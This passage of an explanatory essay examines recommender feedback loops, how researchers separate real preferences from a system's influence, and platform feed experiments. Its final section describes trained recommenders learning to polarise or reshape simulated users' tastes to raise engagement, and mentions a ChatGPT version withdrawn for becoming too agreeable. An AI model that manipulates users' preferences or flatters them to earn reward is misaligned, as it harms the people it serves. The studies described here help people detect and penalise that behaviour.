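P(A gains k clicks) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × [k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = 1/(n + 1)

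The first bracket is the number of orders in which A could gain k clicks, and the second is the probability of any one of those orders. Everything involving k cancels, so all possible splits are equally likely. In the long run, A's share of the clicks is as likely to be near 3% or 97% as near 50%. It ends up above 90% a tenth of the time and below 10% another tenth, so a split of 90 to 10 or wider occurs 20% of the time even though the two items are equally good.

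If the shop had tossed a coin for each visitor instead, A's share after 1,000 visitors would almost certainly be between 45% and 55%.

The shares also stabilize, since one more click hardly changes a total of several thousand. After a year, a manager might see A getting nine times as many clicks as B every month. She could reasonably conclude that readers preferred A, and a forecast that A would get 90% of next month's clicks would be correct.

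How far the books drift apart depends on how many clicks they start with and how the shop uses clicks to choose which book to show. If each book started with ten clicks instead of one, a split of 90 to 10 or wider would arise less than once in 100,000 times, because the first few visitors would matter much less. If the shop showed the books in proportion to the square roots of their clicks, the shares would eventually return to 50–50. But if it always showed whichever book was ahead, the first visitor would determine which book every later visitor saw.

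A small advantage in quality does little to help a book overcome a rival's early lead. Suppose visitors click on A 80% of the times they see it and on B 75%, and the shop again shows the books in proportion to their clicks. In theory A eventually wins, but the ratio of its clicks to B's typically grows by a factor of only about 2.4 while A's clicks grow a million-fold. If B had an early lead of nine to one, A would in practice never catch up.

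### Why a stable system can look better than it is

Machine learning has a general theory of *performative prediction*, which means forecasting something that the forecast itself can change. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it.

Economists met the problem long before. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that it need not. They treated the outcome y as a function of the published forecast ŷ:

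y = R(ŷ)

Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1, and R gives the outcome that follows each published forecast. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast comes true after publication. The graph of R is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right, so it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

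A forecast can come true in this way and still be a poor one. Suppose the bookshop displays the chance p that readers will finish the harbour novel, and that a higher number encourages them to persist:

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the shop displays 0%, 20% of readers finish the book, and if it displays 100%, 80% do. The shop starts at 100%, sees that only 80% finished, and corrects its forecast. It repeats this each month. The last column of the table gives the average squared difference between the forecast and each reader's outcome, which is 1 if she finishes and 0 if she doesn't.

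| | Displayed chance | Readers who finish | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| Second month | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| Third month | 68% | 61% | 0.244 |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

The shop ends up displaying 50%, and exactly half the readers finish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this forecast *performatively stable*, which means that no other forecast better fits the data people produced in response to this one. If the shop retrains on those data, it gets the same forecast.

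Yet the average error grew every month. The shop thought it was correcting its mistakes, but each correction also made readers harder to predict, since a reader with a 50% chance of finishing is harder to predict than one with an 80% chance. In this example, displaying 50% produces a larger average error than displaying any other number. A *performatively optimal* forecast is the one with the smallest error after people have responded to it. Here, that forecast is either 0% or 100%.

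Retraining doesn't always settle down. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which it does, from work by Juan Perdomo and colleagues:

distance from the stable model after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start

Here ε measures how strongly people's behaviour responds to a change in the model. The other two terms depend on how the shop scores errors. β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training adjusts the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. If εβ/γ is less than 1, the distance shrinks every round. For the bookshop it is 0.6, so a displayed number that starts 50 percentage points from the stable one is 30 points away after one round and 18 after two. If readers responded more strongly, the shop might never reach a stable forecast.

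Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change them. The shop can easily check whether its model is stable by collecting new data and seeing whether another model would fit them better. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because data from readers who saw 50% generally don't show what they would have done after seeing 90%.

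They also distinguish two ways to reduce error. *Learning* means predicting people better as they are, and *steering* means changing people so that they are easier to predict. The bookshop's best forecasts both work by steering, since 0% discourages readers and 100% encourages them. They have the same error, although four times as many readers finish the book after the 100% forecast. So a small error doesn't mean that a forecast is good for readers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more broadly that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

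An AI system's predictions became more accurate in an experiment with 201 people because the participants adapted their behaviour to them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants interacted repeatedly with predictions of their own behaviour and saw whether these came true. They didn't know the rule behind the predictions, and the rule never changed. Accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Participants' estimates of the accuracy stayed at about 57.6% on average, so growing trust doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A company that looked only at the accuracy figures might have concluded that its software was learning.

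### Loops that correct themselves

Some predictions make themselves false. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" but did not discuss it further in his essay. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to it and traffic builds up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both predictions that come true because someone made them and predictions that become inaccurate for the same reason.

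A crowded road is worse for each driver, so errors in a traffic forecast tend to shrink as people act on them. Errors in a music chart tend to grow if listeners take a song's popularity as a sign of quality. Errors in the bookshop's match scores could shrink or grow, depending on what the shop records. If it counts only purchases, an inflated score leads to sales that seem to justify the score. If it also counts books that readers abandon, its records will eventually show that a bad book's score is too high, though this will take longer if the score makes readers persist.

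Recommenders can also learn users' real tastes while changing them. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a mathematical model of a recommender that treats users' preferences as fixed, although they drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the system still learns what the population prefers.

A system that rarely explores, meaning that it rarely tries items other than its current best guess, can push users' preferences towards extremes. In the bookshop, a reader with a slight preference for crime would get only crime and grow fonder of it, and the same would happen with romance for a reader who slightly preferred that. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in real people would depend on how much their tastes drift.

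### Do feedback loops narrow people's choices?

Recommenders can widen each person's choices while narrowing everyone's choices taken together. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found this pattern with simulated customers of an online shop, and cites Lee and Hosanagar's earlier finding of it in controlled experiments on a real retail site. If the bookshop persuades a thousand crime readers to try the harbour novel, each reader's shelf becomes more varied, but the shelves also become more alike.

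Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, examined how this develops over time. They started with real data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two years of choices with each of eight recommenders, retrained monthly. Each simulated choice had a fixed probability of coming from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the user chose independently. The researchers tried five probabilities from 0 to 100%.

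They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. In the Amazon simulations, total sales usually became more concentrated as customers followed recommendations more often. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient for all customers combined rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. In one comparison, raising the probability of following a recommendation from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

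The results for music were much milder. Another recommender, ItemKNN, suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen, and on Last.fm it brought new listeners to less popular artists. So whether a feedback loop concentrates demand depends on the recommender and what people are choosing.

Barlacchi and colleagues report that, at the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often spread their listening more evenly than those who followed them less. On Amazon this effect was weak and depended on the recommender. But each user's consumption became more concentrated month by month, however likely they were to follow recommendations. The researchers therefore call the apparent increase in individual variety "illusory".

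That seems too strong. The monthly decline happened at every probability tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, four-fifths of the items they considered were either generally popular or ones they had often chosen before, which would produce considerable repetition even without a recommender. Testing whether recommendations narrowed someone's listening requires comparing it with what the same person would have listened to by that date without them. On Last.fm, that comparison favours the recommenders.

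This way of measuring variety also has problems. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each user's coefficient only from items the user has consumed at least once, so a customer who buys nothing but coffee scores 0, the same as a customer who buys thirty different things once each. The researchers warn that SpectralCF's apparent gain in variety on Last.fm came mostly from users spreading their attention differently among music they already knew, rather than from real exploration.

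Studies of real users also disagree. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations broadened what individuals explored and others in which they reduced the variety of people's listening over time. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which film recommendations became narrower over time, but the people who followed them had a positive experience. The recommendations may have moved closer to what those viewers already liked, or the viewers' tastes may have adapted to the recommendations.

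## How can real preferences be separated from the system's own influence?

The bookshop can't tell whether its recommendations changed our reader's taste over the past two years, because it can't observe the counterfactual. It would need to know what she would have come to like if the system had shown her something else or nothing.

Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, sets out the problem for a single recommendation. Let Yᵀ be 1 if a user would buy an item when the system recommends it and 0 if she wouldn't. Let Yᶜ be the same for when the system doesn't recommend it. The effect of the recommendation is then

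τ = Yᵀ − Yᶜ

Suppose a shop can recommend a book to a customer. Let Yᵀ be 1 if she would buy the book with the recommendation and 0 if she wouldn't, and let Yᶜ be the same without the recommendation. The effect of the recommendation is Yᵀ − Yᶜ. This is 1 if the recommendation leads her to buy a book she would otherwise have passed over, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it stops her from buying a book she would otherwise have bought. The shop either recommends the book or doesn't, so it sees only one of Yᵀ and Yᶜ.

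A company that counts only purchases of recommended items measures Yᵀ alone, which can be very misleading. Sato compared recommenders on partly artificial data that contained both outcomes, with and without a recommendation, for every user and film. Users acted on 30.8% of recommender A's suggestions and 28.5% of recommender B's, so A looks slightly better. But without any recommendations, users would have chosen 49.4% of A's items and only 0.5% of B's. The average effect of a recommendation was therefore −0.186 for A and 0.280 for B. Recommender A suggested films that people already wanted and made people less likely to choose them.

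### Working backwards from the ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover people's original preferences from nothing more than a table of users' ratings. They begin with a simple sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + recommended ratings

Nobody can solve this equation as it stands, because any rating could belong to either part. Sinha and colleagues therefore add five assumptions:

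1. The recommender predicts a user's rating of an item from her ratings of similar items. The prediction becomes an observed rating whenever she follows the recommendation and agrees with it.
2. A probability can stand in for these individual decisions, which are "essentially unknowable without direct human interviews".
3. Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, would be roughly the same without the recommender.
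4. A single number between 0 and 1, α, describes the strength of the feedback. Successive rounds of feedback count in proportion to α, α², α³ and so on.
5. The feedback is weak enough for all these rounds to add up to a finite total.

They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table into patterns. One pattern might be that people who rate sea novels highly tend to rate romances low. Each pattern has a singular value, σ, which measures how strongly it appears in the data. In this model, feedback exaggerates every pattern, and the following formula shrinks each one back to its original strength:

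σ(true) = −1/(2α σ(observed)) + √(1/(4α² σ(observed)²) + 1/α)

Suppose the bookshop finds a pattern with an observed singular value of 1.18. The true value depends on how strong the shop assumes the feedback to be:

| Assumed strength of feedback (α) | True singular value | Exaggeration by the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.18 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 73% |

All three rows fit the observed 1.18 perfectly, so the ratings can't be used to tell which α is correct. The shop could conclude that its recommendations had no effect on this pattern or that they had nearly doubled it. When Sinha and colleagues analysed real data, they set α to 1 throughout, because this separates recommended ratings from the others most sharply. This is reasonable for finding suspicious ratings, but it means they assumed the strength of the feedback instead of measuring it.

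The formula also changes the strength of each pattern but never adds or removes one. If the shop had created a taste for crime fiction in readers who had none, the method would shrink its estimate of that taste but still attribute some of it to the readers. The model's "true" ratings, which Sinha and colleagues call "a convenient fiction", also include the effects of advertisements and friends.

They tested the method by estimating what share of the ratings in several datasets feedback had affected:

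| Dataset | Share of ratings affected |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two datasets) | 3.9% and 4.9% |
| Music Lab, weak influence | 10.7% |
| Music Lab, strong influence | 15.1% |
| Netflix | 26.6% |
| MovieLens (films, three datasets of increasing size) | 28.3%, 30.3% and 38.2% |

The order of the scores is encouraging. According to Sinha and colleagues, the Jester data came from a site without a recommender, and the score is higher for the version of the Music Lab experiment with stronger social influence. They describe the weaker version as having no download counts. But the two datasets have 7,149 and 7,192 users, which add up to all 14,341 participants, so they appear to be the experiment's two runs, and many people in both runs saw counts. If so, the comparison is between two degrees of influence, and the 10.7% score isn't a baseline for no influence.

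Of 40 television series on Netflix, 31 had a higher score for their first season than for their second, as one would expect if people discover a series through a recommendation and then continue on their own.

Other results are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched users' real tastes better, but Netflix users may have followed recommendations less often. The scores are useful for deciding where to look for feedback, but they don't show that recommendations caused 38.2% of anyone's ratings.

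### Correcting for what the system chose to show

Krauth and colleagues use the system's probability of recommending each item to each user. A table of ratings doesn't include this probability, but a company can record it whenever it makes a recommendation.

Suppose the bookshop has 1,000 crime fans and 1,000 other readers. It recommends the harbour novel to each crime fan with 90% probability and to each other reader with 10% probability. Crime fans give the book five stars and the others give it three. The shop therefore collects about 900 five-star ratings and 100 three-star ratings, an average of 4.8, although the average over all its readers would be 4.0. The shop can correct this by dividing each rating's weight by the probability that it would recommend the book to that reader. The 900 ratings then count as 1,000, the 100 also count as 1,000, and the average is 4.0.

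This doesn't require guessing how strong the feedback is, but it does require some randomness. If the shop never recommends the book to romance readers, no weight can make up for the missing ratings. The problem is common because many systems won't recommend the same item to the same person twice. Krauth and colleagues get around it by using ratings from other times when the system could recommend the item, assuming the user would have responded the same way. In simulations, their method produced better recommendations than earlier corrections.

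Weighting and deconvolution both aim to recover preferences, but they correct for different things. Weighting corrects for the shop having asked an unrepresentative group of readers about the book, but not for a recommendation that changed a reader's answer. If a displayed match score had led every reader to add half a star, the corrected average would still be half a star too high. Sato says similar corrections can be regarded as predicting Yᵀ, what people do after a recommendation, rather than the difference the recommendation makes.

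In Krauth and colleagues' basic model, users' preferences also stay fixed while the system learns about them. They explain how to extend it to preferences that change over time. With that extension, the shop could follow our reader's growing fondness for crime novels, but it couldn't determine whether its own recommendations had caused it.

### A natural experiment on Amazon

Measuring how many clicks a recommendation causes is easier than identifying what people actually prefer. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied the clicks caused by Amazon's recommendations without the company's help, using nine months of browsing records, starting in September 2013, from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history.

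About 30% of these people's visits to Amazon product pages came from clicks on recommendations. But someone looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call that kind of click a convenience click, because the recommendation only saved the shopper some effort. A causal click leads to a page the shopper would not otherwise have visited.

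To separate real preferences from the system's influence, researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. During a jump, many more people see the recommendations on that product's page. If demand for a recommended product stays flat at the same time, any extra clicks on it are probably due to the recommendation. The researchers estimated demand from the number of people who reached the recommended product directly, through search or browsing.

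This condition rules out many obvious candidates. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, the book's Amazon page recommended his older ones. Viewers may well have become interested in those too, so extra clicks on them would be weak evidence that the recommendations caused them.

Suppose the harbour novel's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to a recommended book about lighthouses. One day the page gets 1,100 visits and 42 people click through, while direct visits to the lighthouse book stay the same.

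causal click rate = extra clicks / extra visits = (42 − 12) / (1,100 − 100) = 3%

On a normal day, the recommendation would cause about 3 clicks per 100 visits. The page gets 12, so the recommendation causes only about a quarter of them.

Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 such jumps, affecting 4,126 products, and got almost exactly these proportions. The causal click rate was about 3%, and about 25% of recommendation clicks were causal. They conclude that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. This figure is a minimum because the calculation generously assumes that the recommendation could have influenced every visitor on a normal day. Also, people would probably search more if Amazon removed all its recommendations.

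Other features of the study could have made recommendations look less important than they are. No product's traffic is perfectly flat, so the researchers had to choose how much variation to allow, and a stricter limit tends to select recommended products that few people want. The sample over-represented popular products and e-books, and the study covered only the list "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon did not personalise. People who arrive because of a television show may also be less inclined to browse, although the researchers found that visitors during the jumps had, if anything, more interest than usual in that type of product.

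Even a perfect version of this study would measure clicks, not tastes. Suppose the bookshop's recommendations gave our reader her love of crime fiction. She now looks for crime novels by herself, so she would probably have found a recommended one anyway, and the method counts her click on it as a convenience click. The more a recommender has shaped what people want, the fewer of their later clicks this method will attribute to it.

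### Holding recommendations back at random

A company can withhold recommendations from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, without waiting for a jump in traffic. Sharma and colleagues report that a Latin American shopping site did this with 600,000 users for a month in 2012 and found that recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. Their estimate for Amazon is similar, at a quarter of the traffic from recommendations, or roughly 8% of all visits. The agreement is reassuring, although the sites and years differ.

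Sato shows that the company can measure the effect of its recommendations by comparing all purchases between the two groups, but not by comparing only purchases of recommended items. The test needs many users because some people buy far more than others, and these differences have to average out. To compare two recommenders, Sato proposes mixing their suggestions into one list for each user, then comparing what the user does with the items on the list and the items left off it. In simulations, this method needed fewer users.

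A random holdout supplies the missing counterfactual on average, but only from the time the holdout begins. If the bookshop withholds recommendations from our reader this month, she still has the crime novels it sold her last year and the taste she acquired from them. The holdout therefore measures the effect of this month's recommendations on a reader whom earlier recommendations have already influenced.

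### Measuring power instead of preference

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far a company could move people from where they are now, which doesn't require knowing what they originally wanted. They define performative power as

P = sup over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) describes what user u currently does, such as how long she spends on crime novels, and z_f(u) describes what she would do if the company took action f, such as changing its ranking. "Dist" measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. "Sup" means that P is the average change under whichever available action changes people most.

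Nobody can try every possible action. But the most effective action must have at least as large an effect as any other, so measuring the effect of one action gives a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues use the action of swapping the top two items on a page. If they call the resulting average change in how often people choose the top item β, then

P ≥ β

Many researchers have measured the effects of display position. In one study of search advertising that Hardt and colleagues cite, an advertisement in the top position got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have got in second place, an increase of 21% over the second-place average of about 0.0233. Performative power over clicks on that site was therefore at least 0.0048.

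The argument assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. This is plausible for search advertisements but less so for a bookshop with a bestseller list, where one reader's purchase can change what the next reader sees. The result is only a minimum. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power isn't the same as harm. A shop that helped thousands of people find books they loved would have a great deal of power.

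### Accounts that copy real viewers

Outside researchers can't withhold YouTube's recommendations from its users, but they can create accounts and control what those accounts watch. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this to study political videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with the real viewing histories of 125 Americans, most of whom watched a lot of far-right content.

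For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored how partisan each video was, based on its channel, and calculated

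preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

Under all three rules, accounts that only followed recommendations ended up, on average, with more moderate videos than the real people had watched. This gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still remained on the homepage after 90.

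Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular accounts of manipulation by algorithms are overstated. Their results are good evidence against the specific claim that YouTube's recommendations, at the time of the study, pulled people towards ever more extreme videos. They can't say whether the same was true before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations.

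But their formula doesn't isolate preferences that YouTube had no part in shaping. The real people's histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, when they were using YouTube with its recommendations. Some videos on a person's "own" path may have been recommendations she clicked on, and earlier recommendations may have given her the interest that led to others. An automated account can show what YouTube would recommend to someone with a given history, but it can't show whether watching those videos would change a person's opinions, because it has none.

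### Changing real people's feeds

To measure changes in opinion, researchers have to change what real people see. In trials run with Meta around the 2020 US election, replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones had no detectable effect on political attitudes. This may mean that the ranking mattered little, but a trial on X suggests another explanation.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 76% had been using the algorithmic feed before the trial and the rest had not, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm off as well as on. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, from people who kept their existing feed.

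| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

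Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so those activists stay in it after the algorithm is gone. Among people who began with the chronological feed, those who were switched to the algorithm for the seven-week trial would afterwards have 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who were not.

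This makes it hard to find a user's real preferences by switching the system off. Even a chronological feed can reflect the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm may have led the user to some of the accounts in it. Similarly, if the bookshop stopped recommending books to our reader, she might still get newsletters from three crime writers she discovered through its recommendations.

However, the researchers randomised only the feed people used during the trial, not the one they had used before. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, for example in how much they like to be in control, and so may react differently to the same posts. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but unmeasured differences between the two groups could still explain it.

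Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder people's feeds as they load. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

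People who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt colder by 2.48 degrees. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but these effects had faded by the end of the study.

Most participants (74.2%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The 74.2% includes people in the comparison groups, who had nothing to notice, so it doesn't measure how well people detect a reordered feed. But these answers suggest that asking users how a ranking has affected them is a poor substitute for a comparison group.

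A much longer trial found a similarly small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. For example, one ranking moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and another added news from reliable sources with a range of political views. On average, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees.

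The rankings also reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. So time spent, which companies often treat as a sign of what people want, depended partly on the ranking. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall.

Most participants in both browser trials had probably used ranked feeds for years, and their attitudes still shifted, so past exposure evidently doesn't prevent a new ranking from influencing people. The trials with Meta may have found no such shift because a chronological feed is a less targeted change, because followed accounts preserve the algorithm's earlier influence, or because Facebook and Instagram affect political opinions less than X does.

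### What users, researchers and companies can each find out

A user can run limited experiments on herself. Our reader could toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether to use the bookshop's recommendations that week, then note how much she enjoyed what she read. After several months, she would have some idea of their immediate effect. But she couldn't detect a lasting change in her taste, because it would carry over into the weeks without recommendations. She could also open a new account and compare its suggestions with her usual ones. That would show how much the shop personalises its suggestions, but not how she acquired the tastes it now caters to.

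Outside researchers can measure average effects on volunteers, including effects that no volunteer would notice, but they can only work with what reaches the user's screen. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so when they added hostile posts to a feed, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. The browser extensions worked only on desktop computers. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, which protected their independence, but for most participants they had only self-reports that the person had kept to the assigned feed. A later section covers researchers' legal rights to platform data.

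The company can record how likely its system was to make each recommendation, which Krauth and colleagues' correction requires. It can also randomly assign some people to a simpler feed on the day they join, before its system has influenced them, and keep them on it for years. This experiment is the most direct way to learn whether recommendations create tastes, but outsiders cannot easily run it.

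Suppose the bookshop ran such a trial, and after two years 40% of readers with recommendations loved crime fiction, compared with 30% of readers without them. If the recommendations put nobody off crime fiction, they created a quarter of the crime fans in the group that received them. The shop could then tell our reader only that there was about a one-in-four chance that it had given her the taste, assuming she is typical of those fans.

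## Do systems learn to steer people without being told to?

The bookshop could give a reader a taste for crime fiction without anyone meaning to. Its system learns from results, so if changing readers' tastes improves the results, training can favour recommendations that change them. Whether this counts as manipulation, when nobody intended it, depends on the definitions compared earlier. Researchers have repeatedly produced this behaviour with simulated users. Evidence from real platforms is much more limited, although in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had become too agreeable, probably in part because it was trained on users' ratings.

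### Why changing a reader can pay

Suppose the shop's system gets one point for each click. Our reader clicks on 60% of the sea novels it shows her and 40% of the crime novels. But if it shows her the first volume of the crime series on one visit, she becomes curious and has a 90% chance of clicking on a crime novel it shows her on the next.

| Shown on the two visits | First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
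|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, then sea | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sea, then crime | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Crime, then sea | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Crime, then crime | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows her the sea novel, while one that maximises total clicks over both visits shows her crime, giving up 0.2 clicks now to gain 0.3 later. Over ten visits, showing her crime would get 8.5 clicks, compared with 6.0 for sea novels.

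Engineers often make a system count later rewards for less, by multiplying a reward one visit away by a number γ between 0 and 1. Crime then wins if

0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ

which is true whenever γ is above two-thirds. An engineer could therefore change what the shop recommends, and eventually what the reader likes, by adjusting a setting that has nothing to do with her tastes. The sum is also the same whether she has discovered a genre she will always love or picked up a habit she would rather not have.

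Systems that engineers judge on accuracy have a similar incentive, because steering people can make them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system can also become more accurate without changing anyone's mind, by driving some users away. If poetry readers are hard to predict and the shop's poor suggestions drive them away, the system's average accuracy goes up.

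### Polarise first, please later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed a system learning a strategy like the one in the table. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over a sequence of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender trained this way changes people's opinions or preferences to increase later engagement.

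Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated news readers who each received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made a partisan reader more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

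With left-wing readers, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the reader's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, although these readers rarely clicked on them. For the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the readers now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. The system did the reverse with right-wing readers. It showed centrists, whose tastes it could not change, what they already liked.

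A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck to whichever had got the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one earned a similar reward. But it also means a designer in this simulated world could have avoided the problem with almost no loss of reward.

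### Comparing a shift with "safe" shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender will change people's preferences before deploying it. They tested the idea on simulated users because checking the estimates requires knowing people's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

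The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. They gradually adopted tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable in two parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards one region. One trained only for immediate engagement did so much less.

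To decide whether such a shift is a problem, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe" shifts, which the designers trust not to be especially harmful. These include no change and the change that would happen if users saw random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers then calculate how engaging the items a user chose would have been for someone whose tastes had followed a safe shift instead.

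| Recommender | Engagement, given the tastes users ended up with | Given their original tastes | Given their tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that the same users would not have cared for before it changed their preferences. The penalised versions had to maximise the sum of all three measures, so they unsurprisingly did better on the last two. But the penalised long-term recommender got 30% less engagement than the ordinary one, though only about 8% less than the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight sacrifice, but a company that was already getting 7.49 might not consider it slight.

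Because a real company could not look up its users' tastes, the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to train and judge recommenders. Checked against the simulated users' true tastes, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 on the three measures combined and the ordinary one 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated 7.17 for the ordinary recommender, more than twice its true score. A company that relied on such a model might choose the better system and still underestimate how much the worse one was changing people.

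The comparison also depends on the baseline. Random recommendations shifted the simulated users' tastes too, towards the opposite side of the circle. And if a good suggestion led our reader to love poetry, the method could flag the change as suspicious, because her new taste would match neither her old one nor the one she would have developed with random books. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

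### Why short-sighted systems can also move tastes

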